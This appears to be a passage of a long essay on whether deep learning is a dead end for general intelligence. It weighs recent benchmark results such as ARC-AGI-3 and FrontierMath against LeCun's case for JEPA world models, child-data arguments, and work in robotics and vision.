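The largest change was self-supervised pretraining, in which the text itself supplies the labels. It also made the task much broader. For example, knowing something about scales helps to predict the next word after "The scale reads too high because the president's foot is".

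The second addition was attention, the central part of the transformer design of 2017. A convolutional filter combines neighbouring pixels with weights that stay fixed after training. In attention, the network works out for each new text how much each word should draw on every other. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query of one word with the key of another, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The weights follow from the scores:

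weight on word j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all words

In the sentence "The suitcase fell on the lamp because it was top-heavy", "suitcase" might score 3 and "lamp" 1 for the word "it". If we ignore the other words, these scores become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the network's new description of "it" consists mostly of the value list for "suitcase". The same network would compute different weights for a different sentence.

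Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In its simplest form:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)

If the attempt is the correct label and the reward is 1, this is the same step that trains an image classifier. But the model can now learn from solutions that no person wrote down, as long as something can score them.

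Developers also let models reason at length before answering. A network does the same amount of computing for each token, however hard the question, so it might get 347 × 268 wrong if it answers immediately. If it first multiplies 347 by 200, 60 and 8 and writes down 69,400, 20,820 and 2,776, it only has to add them to get 92,996. Each line it writes becomes input for the next, so hard problems can get more computing than easy ones.

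Whether this is still one method depends on what "deep learning" covers. Researchers have kept the layers, the gradients and the small steps through every addition, but they have dropped the idea that one pass through a network trained on labelled examples would be enough. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, complained that the phrase "deep learning based model" is too vague to bet on, since it would also fit a hybrid in which a neural network is only one component. He has a point, because if every system that contains a deep network counts as a success for deep learning, almost no result could count against it. But attention, pretraining and reinforcement learning all work by adjusting a network's weights with gradients, so they are much clearer successes for deep learning than a program that uses a network to suggest moves to a theorem prover.

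### How broad the results are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from September 2026 reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of advanced math problems. The current version of that tier has 43 problems, so 98% corresponds to 42 correct answers. In July 2025, the best score on the original version was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

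OpenAI also credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a very different task from choosing one label out of a fixed list. The conjecture can be pictured as a claim about towns joined by roads. It states that if closing any single road never cuts a town off, there is a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

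On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives independent results for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. The model leads a comparison in which models build interactive 3D programs and people judge the results. It also leads an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, with 79 points to 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

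Someone who thought deep learning was good only for perception would have expected most of these attempts to fail, so that version of the dead-end claim is no longer tenable. But these tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check a proof, run code or inspect a spreadsheet. Ten such successes are therefore weaker evidence about whether deep learning can comfort a grieving client than ten successes on tasks chosen at random from what people do.

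People also disagree about what deep learning would have to achieve to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra likely marks the beginning of AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Enough separately trained skills could satisfy OpenAI's definition, but not ARC Prize's.

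### Puzzles meant to defeat practice

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, and Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes their format. Each puzzle uses coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Two to six examples show a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the first example shows a red shape of three cells and a blue one of seven, and only the blue one remains. The rule could be "keep the blue shape" or "keep the largest shape". In the second example, a green shape has four cells and a red one has nine, and only the red one remains, which rules out "keep the blue shape". The test grid holds a yellow shape of twelve cells and a blue one of five, so the right answer is to keep the yellow one. People find this easy because they already think in terms of objects and sizes.

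The puzzles are difficult for deep learning because each one has a new rule. A classifier gets about a thousand pictures of each category, but the solver gets only a few examples of each rule. This problem is a version of Marcus's experiment with even numbers, in which several rules fit the examples and the network learned the wrong one.

When ARC Prize released a harder second version of its puzzle benchmark in March 2025, leading language models scored in the low single digits. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 54%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without a neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each, a score they describe as on par with the top three competition scores of 2025. Combined with the previous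 year's winning neural network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Explicit rules are therefore extremely cheap and can improve a network's score, but on their own they remain far behind the best language models.

A high score on these puzzles does not require a generally capable system, however. Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million weights on nothing but ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the first version's public puzzles, though it can't do anything else. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained on altered copies of the examples. On the second version, the same approach got about 17%. The puzzles were supposed to prevent a network from learning to infer rules from a few examples, but this one did learn to, mainly for rules of a familiar type.

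### Games without instructions

The third version replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to experiment to discover the goal and the rules, and plan a route through several levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model loses points if it needs more actions than that. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that an average tester would score only about 48% on the public ones, because many people take more actions than the median or don't finish.

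A test of this kind also needs a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

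OpenAI changed both settings so that the system kept its reasoning between moves and summarised the record when it got too long. ARC Prize later offered a similar arrangement, called the Provider Adapter, alongside its Standard harness.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, long records summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official test | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% | |
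| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official test | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for models released in the same year.

The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help, although on different games.

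The Standard figure is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% figure seems fairer, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and that ability is useful outside these games too.

Astra also learned quickly by the test's own measure. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In a separate setup that let Astra run code, it wrote its own tools while playing. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

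ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The official games are not public, which makes them hard to memorise, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. Astra needed few actions, but the 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game, before small bonuses.

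Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet repeats the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no language model has come close to the target on Chollet's benchmark. That was reasonable to write in 2025. Chollet could still reply that he did not mean models with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but then his objection applies only to language models that hardly anyone builds now.

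### Frozen skills

A different objection is that all this breadth, though real, does not amount to general intelligence. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues, much as Chollet does, that a large stock of slowly learned skills is not general intelligence. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

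The main example is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the same few hundred opponents met it repeatedly and found its weaknesses. Its weights were frozen, so it couldn't adapt to them.

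According to the essay, training a model separately on every skill would not solve this. Many jobs have little training data. For example, therapists don't publish recordings of their sessions, and nobody films the operation of obscure factory equipment. Computing power is also limited. The essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

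Part of the essay is now out of date. It asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but less than a year later they were solving open problems in mathematics.

The games are more direct evidence against the main argument. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, even though its weights didn't change while it played. It kept what it learned in its notes and preserved reasoning, which the network reads again before each move, so a network can gain skills while its weights stay fixed. The AlphaStar ratio also describes a program that learned one game almost from nothing, whereas a language model starts a new game with a great deal of relevant experience, as an adult does.

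But a narrower version of the objection remains. ARC-AGI-3 games are short, and their rules don't change in response to the player, so they don't test whether a model could keep up with opponents who study it for a month. A new employee also gets better over a year, and it isn't clear that notes can replace that. Even within a single game, Astra's score dropped from 99.9% to 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. Developers can retrain a model on its experience, but it is still unclear whether they can do this often and cheaply enough for each separate workplace without damaging what the model already knows.

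### Strong reasoning with weak sight

The third premise of the argument from human vision was that intelligence in general requires whatever deep learning lacks in vision. A deep learning system that sees badly but reasons well would be evidence against that premise.

Writing proofs doesn't require vision, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing a model's reasoning separately from its vision. Human testers looked at coloured pictures, but the models received each picture as text, with one character per cell, so they didn't have to recognise anything in an image. A model could score 99.9% on the test even if it failed to find the scale in Karpathy's photograph.

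People can also be bad at a visual task and still be capable in other ways. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had great trouble recognising faces and sometimes failed to recognise his own reflection, but he practised medicine and wrote books. His trouble with faces was poor evidence of what else his brain could do.

Today's models can prove theorems and learn the rules of a small game despite what they still lack in vision. Those gaps might still matter for tasks that none of these tests include, such as predicting how a pile of dishes will slide or noticing that a patient is hiding pain. A model that can't handle visual tasks would fall short of human-level intelligence even if its reasoning were excellent, but that would be a reason to improve its vision, not yet to abandon deep learning.

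Alexander's biologist took success at vision as a sign that the rest of intelligence was near, because perception and thought use similar machinery. Anyone who accepts that should also worry when a model keeps failing at vision. Defenders of deep learning can't consistently count the successes as evidence about thinking and dismiss the failures as merely visual. If the engineer is right, a model can have weak vision and strong reasoning, but then the early successes in image recognition were also weak evidence of progress toward AGI.

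### If a new approach is needed anyway

Ten years later, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander made an argument that doesn't depend on who is right about language models. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long it would take to arrive. He lists the main steps so far: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, mostly think the field went wrong at the transformer or at language models, so the missing idea should be about as big as those.

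Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if the last big step was T years ago, the chance of waiting at least t more years for the next is T / (T + t). This gives a 50% chance of a step as big as the transformer within nine years, and of one as big as deep learning within sixteen. There is a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who are sure that language models will fail can't safely assume AGI is in the distant future.

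He also expects the delay to be short once the idea exists. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building larger systems, and they now have the data centres. If language models stopped improving, the laboratories would try every untried proposal they had, and progress would resume.

The rule's reliability depends on the choice of starting point. If the missing idea is as basic as the multi-layered network of 1967, T is 59 years and the chance of finding it reaches 25% after about twenty years. The rule also estimates when the next big idea will arrive, which might not be the missing one. Hinton's capsule networks, for example, changed very little. They were also hard to run on specialised chips, which weakens the claim that companies could move their computing power to any new approach within a few months.

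## The case for learning from video and action instead of text

Yann LeCun thinks he already has part of the missing idea. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years, left in November 2025, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build an alternative to language models. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he told a Paris audience in September that they are not a viable path to it.

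LeCun rejects the view that deep learning itself is a dead end. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, though he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". His proposal keeps many-layered networks and gradient training, and its best-known versions use transformers. But he wants to replace text as the main source of experience, and next-token prediction as the training goal.

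### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun wants machines to have a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. Someone moving a sofa can often tell that it will get stuck in the doorway unless they tilt it, even if they have never seen that sofa or doorway. LeCun wants a machine to plan in a similar way, by running many possible sequences of actions through its world model and carrying out the one whose predicted result comes closest to the goal.

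He argues that a pure language model can't do this because it writes one token after another without searching for the best answer. Some systems generate many candidates and use another network to choose among them, but he considers that a "very primitive form" of search. He also thinks nobody can fix a language model question by question. Experts can write good answers to common questions, but the possible questions are endless, so a user will eventually ask one they didn't cover and get nonsense.

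These objections were stronger before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and LeCun himself points out that programs and proofs can be checked without an expert. He also concedes that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", a remark The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* repeats from Wired.

In Delhi, LeCun nevertheless said that agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions", and that language models can't make such predictions. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra predicted the consequences of its actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games and tested those predictions, so his claim was too strong. It could still be true of the physical world, where a model can't write an exact simulator for a wet plate or a nervous dog.

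### A four-year-old's terabytes

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes (MB) a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 million MB, or 115 terabytes (TB)

A large language model might learn from 20–30 trillion tokens at about 3 bytes each, or 60–90 TB. So the child has taken in somewhat more data through the eyes than the model has from text. LeCun concluded in a July 2026 talk in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

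Estimates of how much data a child takes in have changed a lot over the years. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checked LeCun's numbers from 2024, reports that he used 20 MB a second, which gives the child over ten times as much data as the model. The post also found another estimate of about 2 MB a second. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 MB a second, which gives the child about 58 TB, slightly less than the model.

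The result also depends on where in the visual system one measures the data. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* calculates a rate of 162.5 MB a second from the eye's 130 million light-sensitive cells. By age four that comes to more than 9,000 TB, about a hundred times the model's text. The retina discards nearly all of this data before the signal reaches the optic nerve.

LeCun said in Delhi that the public internet's text and a child's visual input by age four both come to about 10¹⁴ bytes (100 TB), "so we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text". But if the amounts are about equal, they don't show that there is too little text. His argument also needs text to leave out something the child sees. The byte counts don't establish this, though it is plausible, since few people write down how far a full mug can tilt before it spills.

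The count is more useful in an argument about video. LeCun noted that people upload this much video to YouTube in about 30 minutes. If a child can learn how objects behave from so little, engineers already have plenty of video and mainly lack a good way for machines to learn from it.

Bytes are also a poor measure of information. Someone who stares at a parked car for a minute receives 120 MB, nearly all of it repetition. In a 2024 social media post, LeCun agreed that visual signals are even more redundant than text but replied that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. This is a good point, because a network can predict a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain clues to it. But it also undermines his byte count, because if most of the bytes repeat each other, the 115 TB figure reflects how long the child has been looking and is a very poor measure of how much there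 was to learn.

People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive none of the 115 TB and still reach full human intelligence. They do have touch and hearing, but *Data and “tokens”* estimates touch at about 5 MB a second at the skin, compared with 162.5 MB for vision at the retina. On those figures, a blind child gets about 3% of a sighted child's raw input. If the quantity of sensory data mattered much, losing 97% of it should severely impair intelligence.

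A blind child can still push, drop and grab things and immediately feel what happens. This fits LeCun's emphasis on actions and their consequences better than his emphasis on video. But even extensive action may not be necessary, since some children with spinal muscular atrophy never crawl or walk, and they typically have normal intelligence.

A child hears far less language than a language model is trained on. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes a very talkative household, with 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, and still gets only 105 million words by age four. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets nearly 200,000 times as much. LeCun can explain part of this difference by everything else the child sees and touches, and evolution may explain another part.

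### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models took off. He hoped that a network trained to predict what happens next in a video would have to learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised that this kind of prediction worked so well for text but was much harder for video.

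Video is hard to predict because there are too many possible frames to give each one a probability. A language model needs probabilities for only about 100,000 tokens, but the number of different 256-by-256-pixel colour frames has more than 470,000 digits. If a dog reaches a fork in a path and is equally likely to go left or right, a network trained to minimise the average squared error in the pixels will draw a half-transparent dog on both paths.

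LeCun's solution is to predict a description of the scene that leaves out whatever is unpredictable. He compares this to astronomy. From Earth, planets occasionally seem to reverse direction, and the rules for predicting this are complicated. Once astronomers described the planets as orbiting the Sun, the reason for the reversals became obvious.

He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In V-JEPA 2, the 2025 version for video, training works as follows.

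1. The program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers. The largest version uses 1,408 numbers per block.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks. It outputs a predicted list for each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden blocks. Its lists serve as the correct answers.
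5. The program adds up the differences between the predicted and correct lists, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the total.

If the lists had only two numbers each, and the predictor gave (0.5, 0.1) where the copy gave (0.8, −0.2), the loss would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The training needs no human labels, and the network never has to generate the hidden pixels. The encoder can ignore how individual leaves flutter, because including that detail would make the lists harder to predict.

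But the encoder could also ignore everything, which researchers call collapse. If it gave the same list for every block of every video, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero. V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by never training the copy directly. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, so the correct answers can't quickly shift towards whatever is easiest to predict. LeWorldModel, a much smaller JEPA from 2026 with about 15 million weights, adds a second term to the loss that penalises the encoder unless its outputs are spread out. It plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal.

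*OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, points out a drawback of the design that LeCun mentions less often. A falling JEPA loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network is learning anything useful, because the network also produces the descriptions it has to predict. Researchers therefore have to freeze the encoder, train a small extra network on a labelled task and measure how well it does. A language model's loss is more informative because the text the model has to predict stays the same.

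### From watching to acting

At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of video. That is over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so the system is still far from learning as efficiently as a child.

V-JEPA 2 was good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether a system can name what a hand is doing to an object, it scored 75.3%. SigLIP2, a similar-sized network trained on captioned images, scored 49.9%. On ImageNet, SigLIP2 did better, scoring 88.0% to V-JEPA 2's 84.6%. The networks also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training goal. Still, it supports a moderate version of LeCun's argument, that networks learn things about movement from video that they don't learn from captioned pictures, while captions seem to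 help with naming objects.

In another test, the system had to predict what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had eight times as many weights, scored 27.6%. Accuracy fell when the system had to predict further ahead.

The researchers then turned the network into a world model for a robot arm. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of the arm and a record of its movements. The new predictor uses the current scene and a movement to predict a description of the next scene. To reach a goal, the program encodes a picture of the desired result and tests 800 possible movements in the predictor. It refines the most promising ones over ten rounds, carries out the best movement, takes another picture and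 starts again.

They tried this in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. Octo, the comparison system, had learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The advantage over Octo is large, but each lab ran only ten trials per task. The robot also did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. This may be partly because the researchers supplied two extra pictures for the longer task, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. A robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have those pictures. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

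The experiment also tested LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful. Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place either object. This is good evidence that JEPA can plan quickly on one graphics chip. It is weaker evidence against video generation in general, because the researchers had to adapt Cosmos to robot control themselves and knew of no earlier attempt.

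In March 2026, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues released the successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026), and reported a 20-point improvement in grasping with a real robot. Scores on the other two tests hardly changed, rising from 39.7% to 40.8% for predicting the cook's next action and from 77.3% (for a higher-resolution version of V-JEPA 2) to 77.7% for naming hand movements. The new version is trained to predict descriptions of the visible blocks as well as the hidden ones, with the loss applied at several layers instead of only the last. TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains that this makes the network keep track of exactly where each thing is. That would help with grasping more than with naming actions.

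### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company would begin with fundamental research and was not the kind of startup that "can release a product in three months", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

AMI Labs promises open publications and open-source software. LeCun and his collaborators have published papers on small systems such as LeWorldModel, and on a planner that combines two world models, one for short-term details and one for longer-term predictions. But a September 2026 TechCrunch article described world-model companies, including AMI Labs, as secretive about their progress, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Most of the public evidence for JEPA at a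 large scale comes from Meta's V-JEPA models.

The results from LeCun's circle are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from late May supported the JEPA training goal but found that current models remain brittle. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026). If other researchers confirm this, it will be strong evidence that size can't make up for the wrong training. It would not show that the small model could write a proof or plan a week's work, which are also part of human-level intelligence.

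### A rival view of world models

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, agrees with LeCun about what language models lack. In her November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she calls them "wordsmiths in the dark". She argues that they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, as people do when they park a car or catch a set of keys. She thinks the rest of human thinking, including abstract thinking, depends on this ability. Her examples include Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around.

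Li's historical examples show that spatial thinking can help with abstract problems, but not that all abstract thinking depends on it. She doesn't call language models a dead end. According to People Managing People, she said at a conference that spatial intelligence does not replace them.

Li and LeCun disagree about how to build a world model. LeCun told the Delhi summit that "generative approaches should be abandoned for real-world understanding". Li includes the ability to generate a world in her definition of a world model. In her view, the model should produce scenes that stay consistent as someone moves through them, accept pictures and instructions as well as text, and predict what follows from an action. Her company, World Labs, released Marble, which generates 3D environments, in November 2025. Its successor, Atlas, followed a year later, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

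A generated world has practical uses that a JEPA's lists of numbers lack. A film director can walk through it, and an engineer can put a simulated robot in it. A generator also doesn't need a written-down probability for every possible frame, which LeCun rightly says nobody can produce. Diffusion models, for example, learn to remove noise step by step until a plausible picture remains. These uses don't show whether drawing all those details helps a machine understand a scene, and the robot trial with Cosmos suggests that it can slow planning down a great deal.

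Li also admits that the field still lacks a training goal as simple and general as next-token prediction. So people who want to move beyond text don't yet agree on what models should be trained to do instead.

### Training networks on what children see

If the experience gap comes from the kind of data, a network that learns from a child's own experience should do surprisingly well. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of a boy's waking life, from a camera he wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. One network encoded the video frames and another encoded what adults were saying. Training moved the two encodings closer when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and moved them apart otherwise.

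The researchers then gave the system a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's videos. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of objects from outside his home, its accuracy was only about 35%. So ordinary deep learning can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language, but it generalises much less well than a child does. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake repeated the approach with over 500 hours of video from three children, using automatic transcripts. Networks trained on each child's data learned to connect words with objects, so the earlier result wasn't specific to one child.

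Emin Orhan's *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* (2023) estimates how much more of this experience a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. Orhan trained networks with up to 633 million weights on up to 5,000 hours of video, most of it from a first-person viewpoint. He estimated that a network with 2.5 billion weights, trained on 20,000 hours of sharper video (about as long as a five-year-old has been awake), would roughly match human accuracy on ImageNet.

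This would close most of the experience gap for object recognition, but it is an extrapolation. The proposed network is four times as large as any Orhan trained and would use four times as much video. In 2021 he extrapolated from other training methods and concluded that they would need several orders of magnitude more experience than a human gets in a lifetime. The later estimate is more relevant because he increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the video along with the amount of data. But the two estimates, both careful, differ so much that the exact figure of 20,000 hours deserves little confidence.

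Accuracy on clear photographs is also only part of seeing. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023), Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted pictures. Even the 4-to-6-year-olds coped better than networks trained on ImageNet, and they relied more on shape than on surface texture. From estimates of how many images the children had seen in their lives, the researchers concluded that this robustness required relatively little data.

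One reason people and machines see differently may be that newborns start with blurry vision and poor sensitivity to contrast and colour, which improve as they grow. Zejin Lu and colleagues imitated this in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) by training a network on degraded images and improving them in step with the development of human sight. The trained network relied strongly on shape and recognised distorted images better. This supports those who want to change how networks are trained, since the network's vision became more like a person's without giving up deep learning.

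Children also learn how objects behave. LeCun describes infants of about eight months who throw one toy after another from a highchair and watch them fall. By ten months, a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar reaction in the original V-JEPA by comparing its prediction errors on possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The errors were larger for impossible events, and even a version trained on only a week of video told the two apart better than chance. Networks that predicted pixels, and the multimodal language models of the time, performed closer to chance. This experiment supports LeCun's choice of training goal more directly than the others, though keeping track of hidden objects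 is much simpler than planning a journey.

### Cats, cars and factory robots

LeCun often cites what machines can't yet do in the physical world. In Delhi he said no robot can do what a cat can. He has also long pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, while companies with enormous amounts of driving data still haven't built a car that can drive anywhere.

The driving example has become weaker. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week, and its cars had by then driven over 100 million miles without a human driver. A learner covers perhaps 600 miles in twenty hours. The experience gap is therefore as large as LeCun says, but engineers still built a car that drives itself through a busy city. Waymo's cars operate only in certain areas and rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and remote staff who help when they get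 stuck, so nobody has yet built a car that can drive in an unfamiliar country as a teenager can.

Waymo also uses a world model, but of the kind Li favours. It built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, so its software can practise handling events too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. Such a simulator could supply cases like the baby in the road that worried Yuille and Liu.

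Robots have improved too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google made the first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by training Gemini, a multimodal model that had learned largely from text, to output robot movements as well. If the new version has the same basic design, a model derived from the language models that LeCun calls a dead end is now doing useful physical work. But sorting parts is a narrow task, and a 4% failure rate means 40 mistakes for every 1,000 parts.

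These systems count against LeCun's claim that engineers should abandon language models as a route to human-level intelligence, because adding pictures and actions to a language model has taken robots further than he led people to expect. They don't refute his weaker claim that text alone is too little, since they learned from cameras and movements as well as text. His own approach may need language too. V-JEPA 2's robot could work only towards a goal shown to it in a picture, and some goals, such as putting medicine where children can't reach it, would be hard to show that way. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such world models to language models so that people can tell a robot what they want.

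## How far the gap in object recognition has closed

The second premise of the argument from human vision is that the method is at fault. This is easiest to check for naming objects in pictures, the task where the argument began, because researchers have given similar tests to successive networks for over a decade. When a flaw shrinks, the cause matters. If more pictures or a larger network shrank it, the method was not at fault, while improvement from a new training goal would support the people who blame labelled photographs. Even a new architecture, meaning a new arrangement of a network's layers, would be a change within deep learning.

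### Beating 5.1% on ImageNet

In the ImageNet competition, a program had five guesses per picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, the year of the first deep network, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

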